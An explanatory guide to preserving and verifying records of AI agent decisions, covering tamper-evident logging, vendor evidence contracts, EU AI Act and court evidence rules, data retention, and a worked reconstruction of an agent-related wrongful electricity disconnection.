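Reviewers need to get the public key from somewhere other than the record itself, as they do with an approver's key. Otherwise, a forger could invent a log and supply a key that matches it. The supplier should also keep old public keys, with the dates each was in use, because a review may need one years later.

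If someone steals the private key, they can sign a new record and backdate it. Reviewers can't tell that record from an old one by the signature alone, but they can by using a checkpoint from before the theft, because the thief can't add a record to it.

### The Flight Recorder's measurements

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much overhead these protections add and what they detect. Their Agent Flight Recorder chains its events, puts each batch of 100 in a Merkle tree, and posts a checkpoint for the batch on a public blockchain, a step they call anchoring.

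The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction. A working system could prepare these transactions in the background.

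To test detection, the researchers tampered with a synthetic 10,000-event log at ten positions. In the table, "fork" means a second version of the log.

| Attack | Chain alone | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain caught nine of the ten changes and missed the one to the last event, so its 90% detection rate does not mean that it misses changes at random. The Merkle tree caught that change too because the recorder had already stored the last event's hash in the tree. If an attacker controlled the machine and cut off the end of the log, detecting the cut would require a copy held elsewhere.

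Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a layer-2 network (a cheaper network built on top of a main blockchain), compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed fees, so the real price could be quite different. Smaller batches leave less time for tampering but cost more. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events without a checkpoint. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost from $2.30 to $22.95.

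The 100% rates apply only to events that reached the recorder, since the design isn't meant to capture every event. The researchers also didn't test a signed checkpoint or a timestamping service, either of which might have exposed the same attacks without a blockchain.

### Choosing the level of protection

The right protection depends mainly on who has to believe the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend roughly the following.

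| Who has to rely on the records | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own reviewers | Hash chain in write-once storage | Outsiders have to trust the organisation |
| Two firms with an agreed auditor | Checkpoints in a log that both accept, or with a timestamping service | Both firms depend on whoever runs the log or service |
| Parties who trust no common intermediary | Checkpoints on a public blockchain | Someone still has to keep the records and hand them over |

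A blockchain holds only the hashes, so if the supplier loses the records or refuses to produce them, the customer can show that a log existed but not what it contained. The customer also needs to know which blockchain account belongs to the supplier. Otherwise, the supplier could post two histories from two accounts and later choose between them. Someone should also watch for late checkpoints, since a delay gives the supplier more time to edit the log.

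For most reviews, the electricity supplier needs only the first level. It should use the second level with its contractor, because their contract can name an auditor. A customer harmed by a disconnection has no such contract, so the supplier could send a daily checkpoint to the energy regulator. This would probably be easier to explain to a court than a blockchain, and would need less than a kilobyte a day. If the customer didn't trust the regulator either, the case for a blockchain would be stronger.

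### When a system may say that a record exists

When a program saves a record, the operating system usually keeps it in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails before the write, the record is lost, and signatures or chains can't recover it. A program can force the data to disk and wait for confirmation, but this is much slower.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that software shouldn't imply that evidence is safe before it is. In the paper's prototype, a policy check produces a signed receipt with a "durable" field, which is true only if the system has forced the record to disk and the operating system has confirmed the write. In the faster, buffered mode, the receipt is still valid, but the field is false.

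Beshane measured both modes on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four workers (parallel threads that send requests).

| Mode | Receipts per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buffered | 27,193 | 141.9 microseconds |
| Forced to disk | About 242 | About 16 milliseconds |

Adding workers did not raise the forced rate, which stayed near 243 records a second with one, four or eight workers because only one record at a time can take the next place in the sequence. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight. Other disks will give different figures, but a busy organisation should expect a large gap.

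If a company's agents make 200 decisions a second, and its software acts on each one 50 milliseconds before writing the record, a crash could lose the records of ten decisions (200 × 0.05) that had already taken effect. If one of those decisions was to disconnect a household's electricity, reviewers might find no record of why.

Forcing each record to disk before acting would prevent this. On Beshane's computer, however, 200 records a second is 82% of the maximum, so records would queue during a brief surge to 300. The company could force several waiting records to disk at once, a common technique in databases, or force only those for high-risk actions.

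A record on one disk can still be lost if the disk fails. Beshane's "durable" doesn't guarantee a second copy, and it relies on the operating system and the disk to do what they report. If the supplier needs a record to survive the loss of a whole machine, it should wait until a second machine has confirmed its copy.

After a crash, Beshane's prototype removes an incomplete record at the end of the log, since the crash probably interrupted the write. It refuses to start if a complete record is corrupt or a sequence number is missing. If a caller repeats a request because it never received the reply, the prototype returns the original decision instead of logging a second one. Opening and checking a log of 100,000 records took about two-thirds of a second.

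A success message is not always evidence of a record. In a test of NovaFabric with 314 machines, the server answered 41,774 uploads with a success code while its database had no tables to write to. A setup step had failed, but the server had started anyway. The main records were safe in separate storage, but the index for finding them didn't exist. An earlier version of NovaFabric had recorded no human approvals, network calls or file changes, and reported no error. The supplier could catch such failures by regularly sending a test event through the whole system and reading its record back.

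### Whether an action should wait for its receipt

A full disk or a broken connection may prevent the software from writing a receipt. Beshane's prototype stops making decisions if a write fails. NovaFabric keeps the agent running, because its designer doesn't want logging to interrupt it, and drops or summarises records when it runs out of space. Neither rule suits everything the supplier's agent does.

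The gateway should force a receipt to disk before it sends a disconnection order. If that fails, it should send nothing, just as it would if its stop list were unavailable. If the gateway crashes after sending the order, there will be a receipt for the order but none for the outcome. The gateway should then check with the receiving system before trying again, as it would after a handoff times out.

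**Handoffs and stops should go ahead even when they can't be logged.** If the disk is full when an employee tries to stop a disconnection, refusing the stop would put the household at risk. The software should send the stop, try to log it on another machine, and keep trying until the stop is recorded.

**Low-risk lookups can continue while logging is down.** When logging resumes, the software should write an entry such as "37 records dropped between 10:04:10 and 10:06:55". Reviewers would then know that the log can't show whether a particular lookup took place during that gap. If the software can't count the dropped records, it should at least log when the gap started and ended.

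An attacker could exploit the last rule by filling the disk and then using the agent to look up customers' data without leaving a record. A logging failure should therefore alert someone outside the agent's team immediately, and lookups should stop too if the failure lasts more than a few minutes.

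## Keeping the records, getting them from vendors, and what the law requires

The supplier can protect only the records it has. Much of the evidence about 3 March may be with other companies, such as the vendor that runs the agent, the model's provider, the chat platform and the disconnection contractor. Each decides how long it keeps data and what it hands over, and one of them may be at fault.

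### What a screenshot leaves out

When the supplier requests evidence, a vendor may send a screenshot of its dashboard. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that vendor dashboards are designed for a log that people can edit and that a single party both writes and reads. Such a log is good enough for debugging, but not for reviewing whether that party made a mistake.

Suppose the vendor's screenshot, titled "Handoffs, 3 March", has no row for the ventilator case, but the supplier's case system has a ticket for it. The screenshot must then be misleading, which could have happened in several ways.

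| Missing from the screenshot | How it could mislead | What to request instead |
|---|---|---|
| The query | The search covered one queue and the ticket went to another | The full query, with who ran it and when |
| Filters | A filter for open tickets hid one that an employee had closed | An unfiltered export, with a count of all the rows |
| Time zone | In California time, an acceptance at 15:40:31 UTC appears as 07:40:31, more than six hours before the customer's call | Times in UTC, with the clock source |
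| Raw fields | The display says "escalated" for a ticket that nobody has opened | Every stored field, with the meaning of each code |
| Later edits | The page shows today's version of the record | All earlier versions, with the account that made each change |

A screenshot can still show what an operator saw on a particular day and help reviewers work out which fields exist. If the vendor will provide only a screenshot at first, the supplier should note who took it, when, and from which account, and keep pressing for the export.

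### What to agree before signing

After an incident the supplier has little leverage over a vendor that may be liable, so the time to settle these terms is before it signs the contract. A contractual right to the records is also the most direct way to meet Zhao and colleagues' condition that reviewers can obtain them from named writers. The contract should require:

- a raw export in an open format, with event, case and account identifiers
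- the name of the system that wrote each record, and of the person who exported it
- a hash of each exported file, sent separately
- a stated retention period for each kind of record, including copies held by the vendor's own subcontractors
- written notice, say 30 days, before the vendor deletes records early or shortens a period
- a deadline, such as one working day to confirm that deletion has stopped and five to deliver the export.

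The vendor's systems also have to store the supplier's correlation identifier, or nobody can join the export to other records. The hashes show only that the files have not changed since the export. Detecting earlier changes requires a checkpoint that the vendor sent out before the incident.

With those terms in place, a request on 4 March could be short:

> Please stop the deletion of all records for this case number and this account dated from 00:00 UTC on 3 March to 12:00 UTC on 4 March 2026. Please export all of these records without filters, including all stored fields, earlier versions and deleted entries, and name the system that wrote each record. Please confirm by tomorrow that deletion has stopped, and deliver the files by 11 March.

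A right to records helps only if the records exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes organisations that take three days to answer a request for logs, then say they can't find them or never stored them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The supplier can check for both problems by picking an ordinary case from the previous month and requesting the full export from every vendor involved.

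The supplier may have no contract with the model's provider, so it needs to consider the provider's retention terms separately. OpenAI keeps Responses API data for 30 days by default, while EU law will require the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for six months. Retention periods vary between providers and between products, and providers revise them, so the supplier should save a dated copy of the terms. It should also have the agent's vendor promise to pass on any request to stop deletion. Keeping its own context snapshots is safer still, because the supplier then needs the provider's copy only as a check.

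Ezell and colleagues recommend that both developers and deployers retain information about incidents and give it to investigators on request. They note that existing AI incident databases usually lack potentially sensitive material because reporting is voluntary. A vendor that isn't required to share such material has the same reasons to withhold it from a customer.

### Two cases where the other side held the evidence

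Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Horizon was conventional software with no AI. It showed shortfalls in branch accounts, which prosecutors treated as evidence of theft or false accounting.

Fujitsu, which had built Horizon and ran it, held the detailed audit data. Branch managers couldn't retrieve it themselves. The Post Office could, but its contract allowed only a limited number of requests each year without extra charge. In some prosecutions, the Post Office never obtained the data.

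In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch, so a reviewer with only the branch's transaction list could have blamed the wrong person.

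Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors. The Post Office told the claimants in *Bates* that earlier versions of the log's entries were not available. After the trial, it emerged that Fujitsu had kept them.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. It held that convictions were unsafe where the prosecution had depended on data from the Post Office's Horizon system, with no independent evidence of a loss, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by legislation in 2024.

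The Horizon contract suggests that supplier contracts should also bar vendors from capping or charging for requests for evidence about an incident. A cap gives the customer a reason to do without that evidence.

**Benavides v. Tesla.** On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

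The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found traces of the upload, and Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

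The traces of the upload mattered because they gave the plaintiffs a specific file to request. The supplier can easily create similar evidence by having its gateway log every file it sends to a vendor, with the name, time and hash. If a vendor later says it never had a file, the supplier can point to the log entry.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

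Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to the size of the award and to what it regards as a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features. A reversal on either ground would not change how the data came to light.

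### What the EU AI Act requires

Four provisions of the EU AI Act deal with logs and incidents, all for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are mainly those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III and those in regulated products (Annex I). The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system.

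| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them, and inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the evidence |

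The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

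Logs must be kept for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

**Incident reports.** According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

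- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the Article 73 duties. A vendor that takes a month to export its logs is therefore much too slow.

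After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission under this rule. The rule refers only to investigations, so it is unclear whether it also covers an urgent repair or a routine automatic update. The supplier should assume that it does, and archive the agent's exact version, prompt and rules before anyone changes them.

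### Dates, and whether the supplier is covered

None of these duties applied to the supplier on 3 March 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It does not change the wording of the four provisions, but under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the start date for Articles 12, 19 and 26 has moved to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products.

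Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, since the amendment did not postpone its chapter. It may bind almost no one yet, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the 2027 and 2028 dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts systems without such changes from both Article 73 and the logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

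An agent that the supplier bought in 2026 and never significantly changed could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely.

Whether an arrears agent is high-risk is also debatable. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Under the European Union's amended text, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency or user assistance. The supplier would probably describe its agent as customer service, but a household with a ventilator could reasonably argue that the agent's failure would endanger health and safety.

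The supplier may also be the provider. If it had the agent built and put the agent into service under its own name, it would have to report incidents itself.

### What the Act leaves open

Zhao and colleagues observe that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. It also does not require an independent writer for the records or any safeguard that would reveal changed entries.

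The retention duties cover logs that the AI system itself generates. In the disconnection case, those would be the harness's entries at 14:02:09 and 14:02:10, which show that the rule matched and the agent issued a handoff. The ticket without the ventilator sentence came from the case system, the order that ran came from the order system and the contractor, and the meter recorded the loss of power. A supplier could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to say who received what context or whether the workflow stopped.

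Both duties also cover only logs under the company's control, so if a vendor hosts the logs, the deployer may have nothing to keep. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them. An amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article does not mention incident records by name, and the deployer is not a party to the agreement. None of these provisions gives the harmed customer a right to see the logs.

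The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template later that year and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

Two technical standards in preparation should add detail on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached the stage in 2025 where national standards bodies vote on a draft. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, written to support the AI Act. A company that follows a European standard can be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the EU has listed the finished standard in its Official Journal, so a vendor that advertises compliance with the draft has no such presumption. The EU amended the Act partly because standards were late.

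### Getting a record admitted in a US court

US federal courts apply several rules to electronic records, and a receipt that satisfies reviewers will not automatically satisfy a judge.

**Authentication.** Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence that it is what they say it is. For a computer record, they can describe the system that made it and show that the system produces accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) allow a qualified person to certify this in writing, so a witness usually doesn't have to testify. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. The certification usually shows that the copy's hash matches the original's, which is a reason to have vendors hash their exports.

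Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event it describes. The business must regularly make and keep such records, and the other side can still have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy.

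Many courts hold that data a machine generates by itself are not hearsay, because the rule concerns statements by people. A meter reading would then need only authentication. An employee's note needs the business-records exception or some other ground for admission. Whether the customer's statement about the ventilator is hearsay depends on what it is offered to prove. If the household offers it to show that the supplier had been warned, it is not hearsay, because all that matters is that the customer said it. If someone offers it to show that there was a ventilator in the house, the business-records exception may not be enough, since the customer was not working for the supplier.

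Whether a record was made routinely can affect whether a court treats it as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as one, partly because the statement was mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railway. Receipts that the gateway writes for every order have a much stronger case for being treated as business records than an account that a manager commissions after a complaint.

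**Lost evidence.** Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The rule provides no remedy if another source can replace the information. If the information can't be replaced and its loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

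A supplier that carelessly let its transcript access log expire would therefore probably escape the worst penalties, even though the household would have lost the evidence.

**Proposed Rule 707** would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same conclusions would count as expert testimony if they came from a person. The evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee that drafts the evidence rules published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026.

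The rule would probably not cover a log entry stating that an order ran at 09:15. It might cover an AI system's conclusion that a customer was "not medically vulnerable" or a model's analysis of the incident logs. The proposal still needs approval from the judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has a period to object. On the normal timetable, the earliest it could take effect is December 2027.

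### The English presumption about computers

English law once required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly saves time when nobody disputes it. But a defendant who wants to challenge it is at a disadvantage, because evidence of a fault is likely to be in the error logs of the company that runs the system. The Horizon defendants were in that position. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the rule.

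An AI agent adds a further difficulty, because its records can be incomplete even when the software works correctly. The software in the disconnection case may have worked as its designers intended when it cut off the end of the conversation. A court could be badly misled if it presumes that the computer was working correctly and treats that as proof that the record is complete.

### How much storage the records need

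Suppose the supplier's AI systems make 50,000 decisions a day, and the records of each one take up 40 kilobytes. Forty kilobytes is enough for a conversation as long as the one on 3 March (6,200 tokens of English is roughly 25 kilobytes of text), plus the receipts and the ticket.

50,000 × 40 kilobytes = 2 gigabytes a day

2 gigabytes × 183 days = 366 gigabytes

Six months of records would fit on an ordinary laptop, but the supplier should put them in write-once storage instead. Keeping call recordings would take much more space, because ten minutes of telephone-quality audio takes about 4.8 megabytes, or 120 times as much as the text records of a decision.

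Six months is too short for many disputes. In England, people generally have three years to bring a claim for personal injury and six for breach of contract. At 2 gigabytes a day, three years of records come to about 2.2 terabytes and six years to about 4.4. Storing either amount would not be a serious expense for an electricity supplier, so cost is a poor reason to delete evidence after six months, and privacy is a better one.

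### Minimisation and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. It gives extra protection to health data. An archive of 50,000 decisions a day would contain many remarks about illness, debt and family trouble, nearly all from customers whose cases went well.

The supplier can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods.

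| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and snapshots from ordinary cases | Six months | Most complaints arrive by then |
| The same records for cases that led to a disconnection or matched H-2 | Three years | A customer may claim for an injury |
| Receipts, with no free text | Six years | They are small, and a contract dispute may need them |
| Anything relevant to a complaint or claim | Until the matter closes | The supplier must be able to answer it |

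If one decision in a hundred belongs in the second row, three years of those full records take up only about 22 gigabytes. Like any selection method, this one can miss relevant cases. If a customer mentioned a ventilator and the rule didn't detect it, the decision would be in the first row unless the case ended in disconnection.

A customer can also request erasure. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The legal-claim exception covers a record in an actual or likely dispute, but it would be hard to use it to justify keeping every conversation in case somebody sues.

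Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the links, so The Flight Recorder keeps the contents of each event separate and puts only a small fixed-size record containing their hash into the chain. The supplier can then erase the contents, and the chain will still pass its check.

The hash that remains may be personal data, particularly if it sits next to an account number or if someone could guess the original text. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for one recipient but not another, depending on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the person. An auditor who holds only a daily checkpoint is unlikely to be able to do so, but the supplier usually can because it has the account list. If the supplier adds a separate random salt to each hash and deletes the salt along with the text, the remaining hash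 will be of little use to anyone trying to guess the contents.

### Separate keys

If the supplier encrypts each record with a separate key, it can disclose one case without opening the rest and can make a record unreadable by destroying its key. Destroying the key is especially useful for backups and write-once storage, where nobody can delete the file.

Disclosure and erasure need different key designs. The Flight Recorder computes each event's key from a key for its batch, and each batch key from a single master secret. This is convenient for disclosure, since the supplier has only one secret to guard and can produce any key on demand. It does not work for erasure, because anyone with the master secret can recompute a key after the supplier destroys it.

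To erase individual records, the supplier would need to generate a random key for each case and store it where it can be permanently deleted, including from backups. The supplier would then have many more keys to manage, and accidentally losing one would destroy evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave the event's time, the tool's name and the recorder's identity unencrypted. An entry for a tool named "register_medical_device" would reveal something about a household even if nobody could read the rest.

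### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a dispute. For the disconnection, it should cover the household's case and account, the versions of the prompt, policy and ticket template in force that day, the encryption keys, and the copies held by vendors. People often forget the keys, and if a scheduled job destroys them after six months, nobody will be able to open the encrypted files the supplier preserved.

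Courts can order much wider holds. In May 2025, in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including some from conversations users had deleted. OpenAI's continuing obligation ended that September. A supplier that promises customers that it will delete records after six months should therefore tell them that a court order or an open claim can extend that period.

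A hold also needs an owner, a written reason and a review date. In Help Net Security's interview, Wityak similarly advises companies that decide not to fix a known risk immediately to write down the reason and when they will look at it again, because a problem that someone noted and then forgot is hard to defend. When the claim closes, the owner should release the hold in writing and tell every vendor that received it, so that normal deletion can resume.

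## Reconstructing an incident, and rehearsing it beforehand

On the morning of 4 March the supplier's first job is to get the household's electricity back on. The review should start straight afterwards and go through these steps in order:

1. Preserve the records and the current versions of everything before repairing anything.
2. Copy the records, and log who handles each copy.
3. Take each witness's account separately.
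4. Align the clocks.
5. Join the records by correlation identifier.
6. Mark the gaps.
7. Reach a verdict on each claim.
8. Report lost or missing records as findings of their own.

The order matters because a repair can destroy evidence, and a timeline that staff see too early can change what they remember.

### Preserving and copying the evidence

An engineer who finds out why the ventilator sentence was missing from the ticket will want to fix the handoff software at once. Saving the old version first, along with the agent's prompt, the rules and the ticket template, takes only a few minutes. If other households could lose electricity in the meantime, staff can suspend all disconnections, which protects people without altering the evidence.

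Reviewers should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. A restart can erase tasks that an agent holds in memory, the workflow engine stops showing who paused a step once the workflow closes, and the model's provider may delete its copies after 30 days.

Each file also needs a chain of custody, which is a list of everyone who has handled it. The first entry for the case system's log might read:

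> File 7 contains all fields of the case system log from 3 March 00:00 to 4 March 12:00 UTC, in 212,408 rows. Reviewer A exported it on 4 March at 13:20 with saved query 7 and sent its hash to the auditor. The original is in write-once storage. Reviewer B received a working copy at 13:45.

Reviewers analyse only the working copy. If the contractor later claims that someone edited the log during the review, anyone can recompute the hash of the original and compare it with the auditor's. That comparison can reveal only edits made after 13:20, so the review shouldn't start late.

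### Taking witnesses' accounts

The employee who accepted the ticket, the people who run the agent and the contractor's dispatcher may all remember something useful. Reviewers should speak to each of them alone, before anyone sees the timeline. People who compare recollections tend to settle on one version, which reviewers could then mistake for three independent accounts.

Reviewers will get a more reliable account if they first ask the employee "What did you see when you opened the ticket?" rather than "Did you notice the ventilator?", because the second question reveals the right answer. They can then show the employee the records and ask about any differences from the employee's account. If the employee says they never opened the transcript, then sees the timeline and remembers opening it, the report should include both statements in order.

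An account belongs next to the verdict, where readers can decide how much weight to give it, but it doesn't replace a record that the decision rule requires.

The people who run each system can also explain what its log leaves out. For instance, they may be the only ones who know that the case system marks tickets as accepted when it assigns them automatically.

### Aligning clocks, joining records and marking gaps

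If two systems exchanged a request and a reply, reviewers can estimate the difference between their clocks. Suppose the supplier's gateway sent a request at *t*₁ and received the reply at *t*₄, both by its own clock. By the contractor's clock, the request arrived at *t*₂ and the reply left at *t*₃. The contractor's clock is ahead of the gateway's by about:

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) ÷ 2

| Event | Clock | Time |
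|---|---|---|
| Request leaves the gateway (*t*₁) | Gateway | 10:00:00.0 |
| Request reaches the contractor (*t*₂) | Contractor | 09:58:00.3 |
| Reply leaves the contractor (*t*₃) | Contractor | 09:58:00.5 |
| Reply reaches the gateway (*t*₄) | Gateway | 10:00:00.8 |

Here the differences are −119.7 and −120.3 seconds, so the contractor's clock is about 120 seconds slow. The exchange took 0.8 seconds and the contractor's system used 0.2 of that, so the messages spent 0.6 seconds in transit. The estimate can be off by at most half of that, 0.3 seconds, even if all the delay was in one direction. Reviewers should keep the original times next to the corrected ones, and repeat the calculation at the other end of the period in case a clock drifted.

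Reviewers can then join the records by correlation identifier and search by account number for any records that didn't match. Entries that match neither go on a separate list, because one may belong to the case.

A gap in a timeline may mean that a log was lost or that no system was recording, but readers can mistake it for a time when nothing happened. Each gap therefore needs its own line, with its start and end, the system that should have written a record, and the claims the gap affects.

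### Reaching verdicts and reporting lost records

Two reviewers should separately apply the decision rules to the finished timeline, then compare verdicts. If they disagree, a rule may be ambiguous. Rewriting it during the review would let them choose the verdict, so they should report the verdict under each reading and fix the wording for future reviews.

Lost and missing records go in a separate list, with a date and the name of someone responsible for fixing each one. An undecidable verdict can sound neutral, and a team that lost its log shouldn't benefit from that. The same gap probably affects other households too.

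### What a rerun can test

Rerunning the agent can't establish what it did on 3 March, and a rerun is especially misleading when a complaint prompted the review. Suppose an agent randomly leaves a medical detail out of 1% of its handoff notes. Over 10,000 handoffs, about 100 households get a bad note, and the complaints come from those households. When reviewers rerun one of these cases, the new note will include the detail about 99 times in 100, so reviewers who assume the original note matched it would wrongly clear the agent nearly every time.

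Reruns are much more useful for testing an explanation. If the detail is missing from the note in 40 of 100 reruns, something in that household's case probably makes the failure more likely. Reviewers can look for it by changing one thing at a time.

They can test a repair the same way. Suppose they run the agent 50 times from the stored context with the old handoff form and 50 times with a form that has a field for the reason. If 4 notes mention the ventilator with the old form and 48 with the new one, the supplier should adopt the new form, though these counts don't show what the agent wrote in the original note.

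The software that cut the conversation is easier to test, because ordinary code normally cuts the same text in the same place every time. A rerun would show how the ventilator sentence was lost, but the stored ticket is still the evidence that it was lost on 3 March.

### The merged timeline of the disconnection

Put together, the records of the disconnection case look like this. Times are on 3 March unless the table gives another date.

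| Time | Event | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30:00 | The disconnection order goes to the contractor | Order system |
| 14:02:07 | The customer says that someone at home depends on a powered ventilator | Conversation platform |
| 14:02:09 | The H-2 rule returns "true" | Harness |
| 14:02:10 | The agent issues the handoff | Harness |
| 14:02:12 | The case system creates a ticket without the ventilator sentence | Case system |
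| 14:02:12 to 09:15, 4 March | **Gap:** the employee may have opened the transcript | None, because the supplier didn't log openings |
| 15:40:31 | An employee accepts the ticket | Case system |
| 15:47:05 | The employee presses stop | Case system |
| 15:47:06 | The engine logs the cancellation request | Workflow engine |
| 15:47:19 | The last worker confirms that it has stopped | Workflow engine |
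| No entry | A cancellation reaches the contractor | Contractor's order log |
| 09:15, 4 March | The contractor's order runs and the electricity goes off | Meter |

The failure becomes obvious only when the logs are compared side by side. Each team could have checked its own log and found little wrong. The employee dealt with the ticket within seven minutes of accepting it, the engine stopped cleanly, and the contractor carried out an order that nobody had cancelled.

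The timeline leads to these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Record to add next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handoff fired | Supported | The employee's acceptance at 15:40:31 | An entry when nobody accepts an H-2 ticket within its time limit |
| The medical fact was in the ticket | Contradicted | The complete stored ticket | The sentence that triggered the handoff, in a required field |
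| The employee opened the transcript | Undecidable | None | A log of transcript openings |
| The supplier stopped the disconnection | Contradicted | The contractor's log and the meter | The contractor's reply to each cancellation, with the order number |

The supplier therefore met H-2's requirement for a handoff but not its requirement to stop the disconnection. Reviewers can report that the employee's ticket did not mention the ventilator, but they can't say whether the employee ignored the ventilator or never knew about it, because the log of transcript openings is missing.

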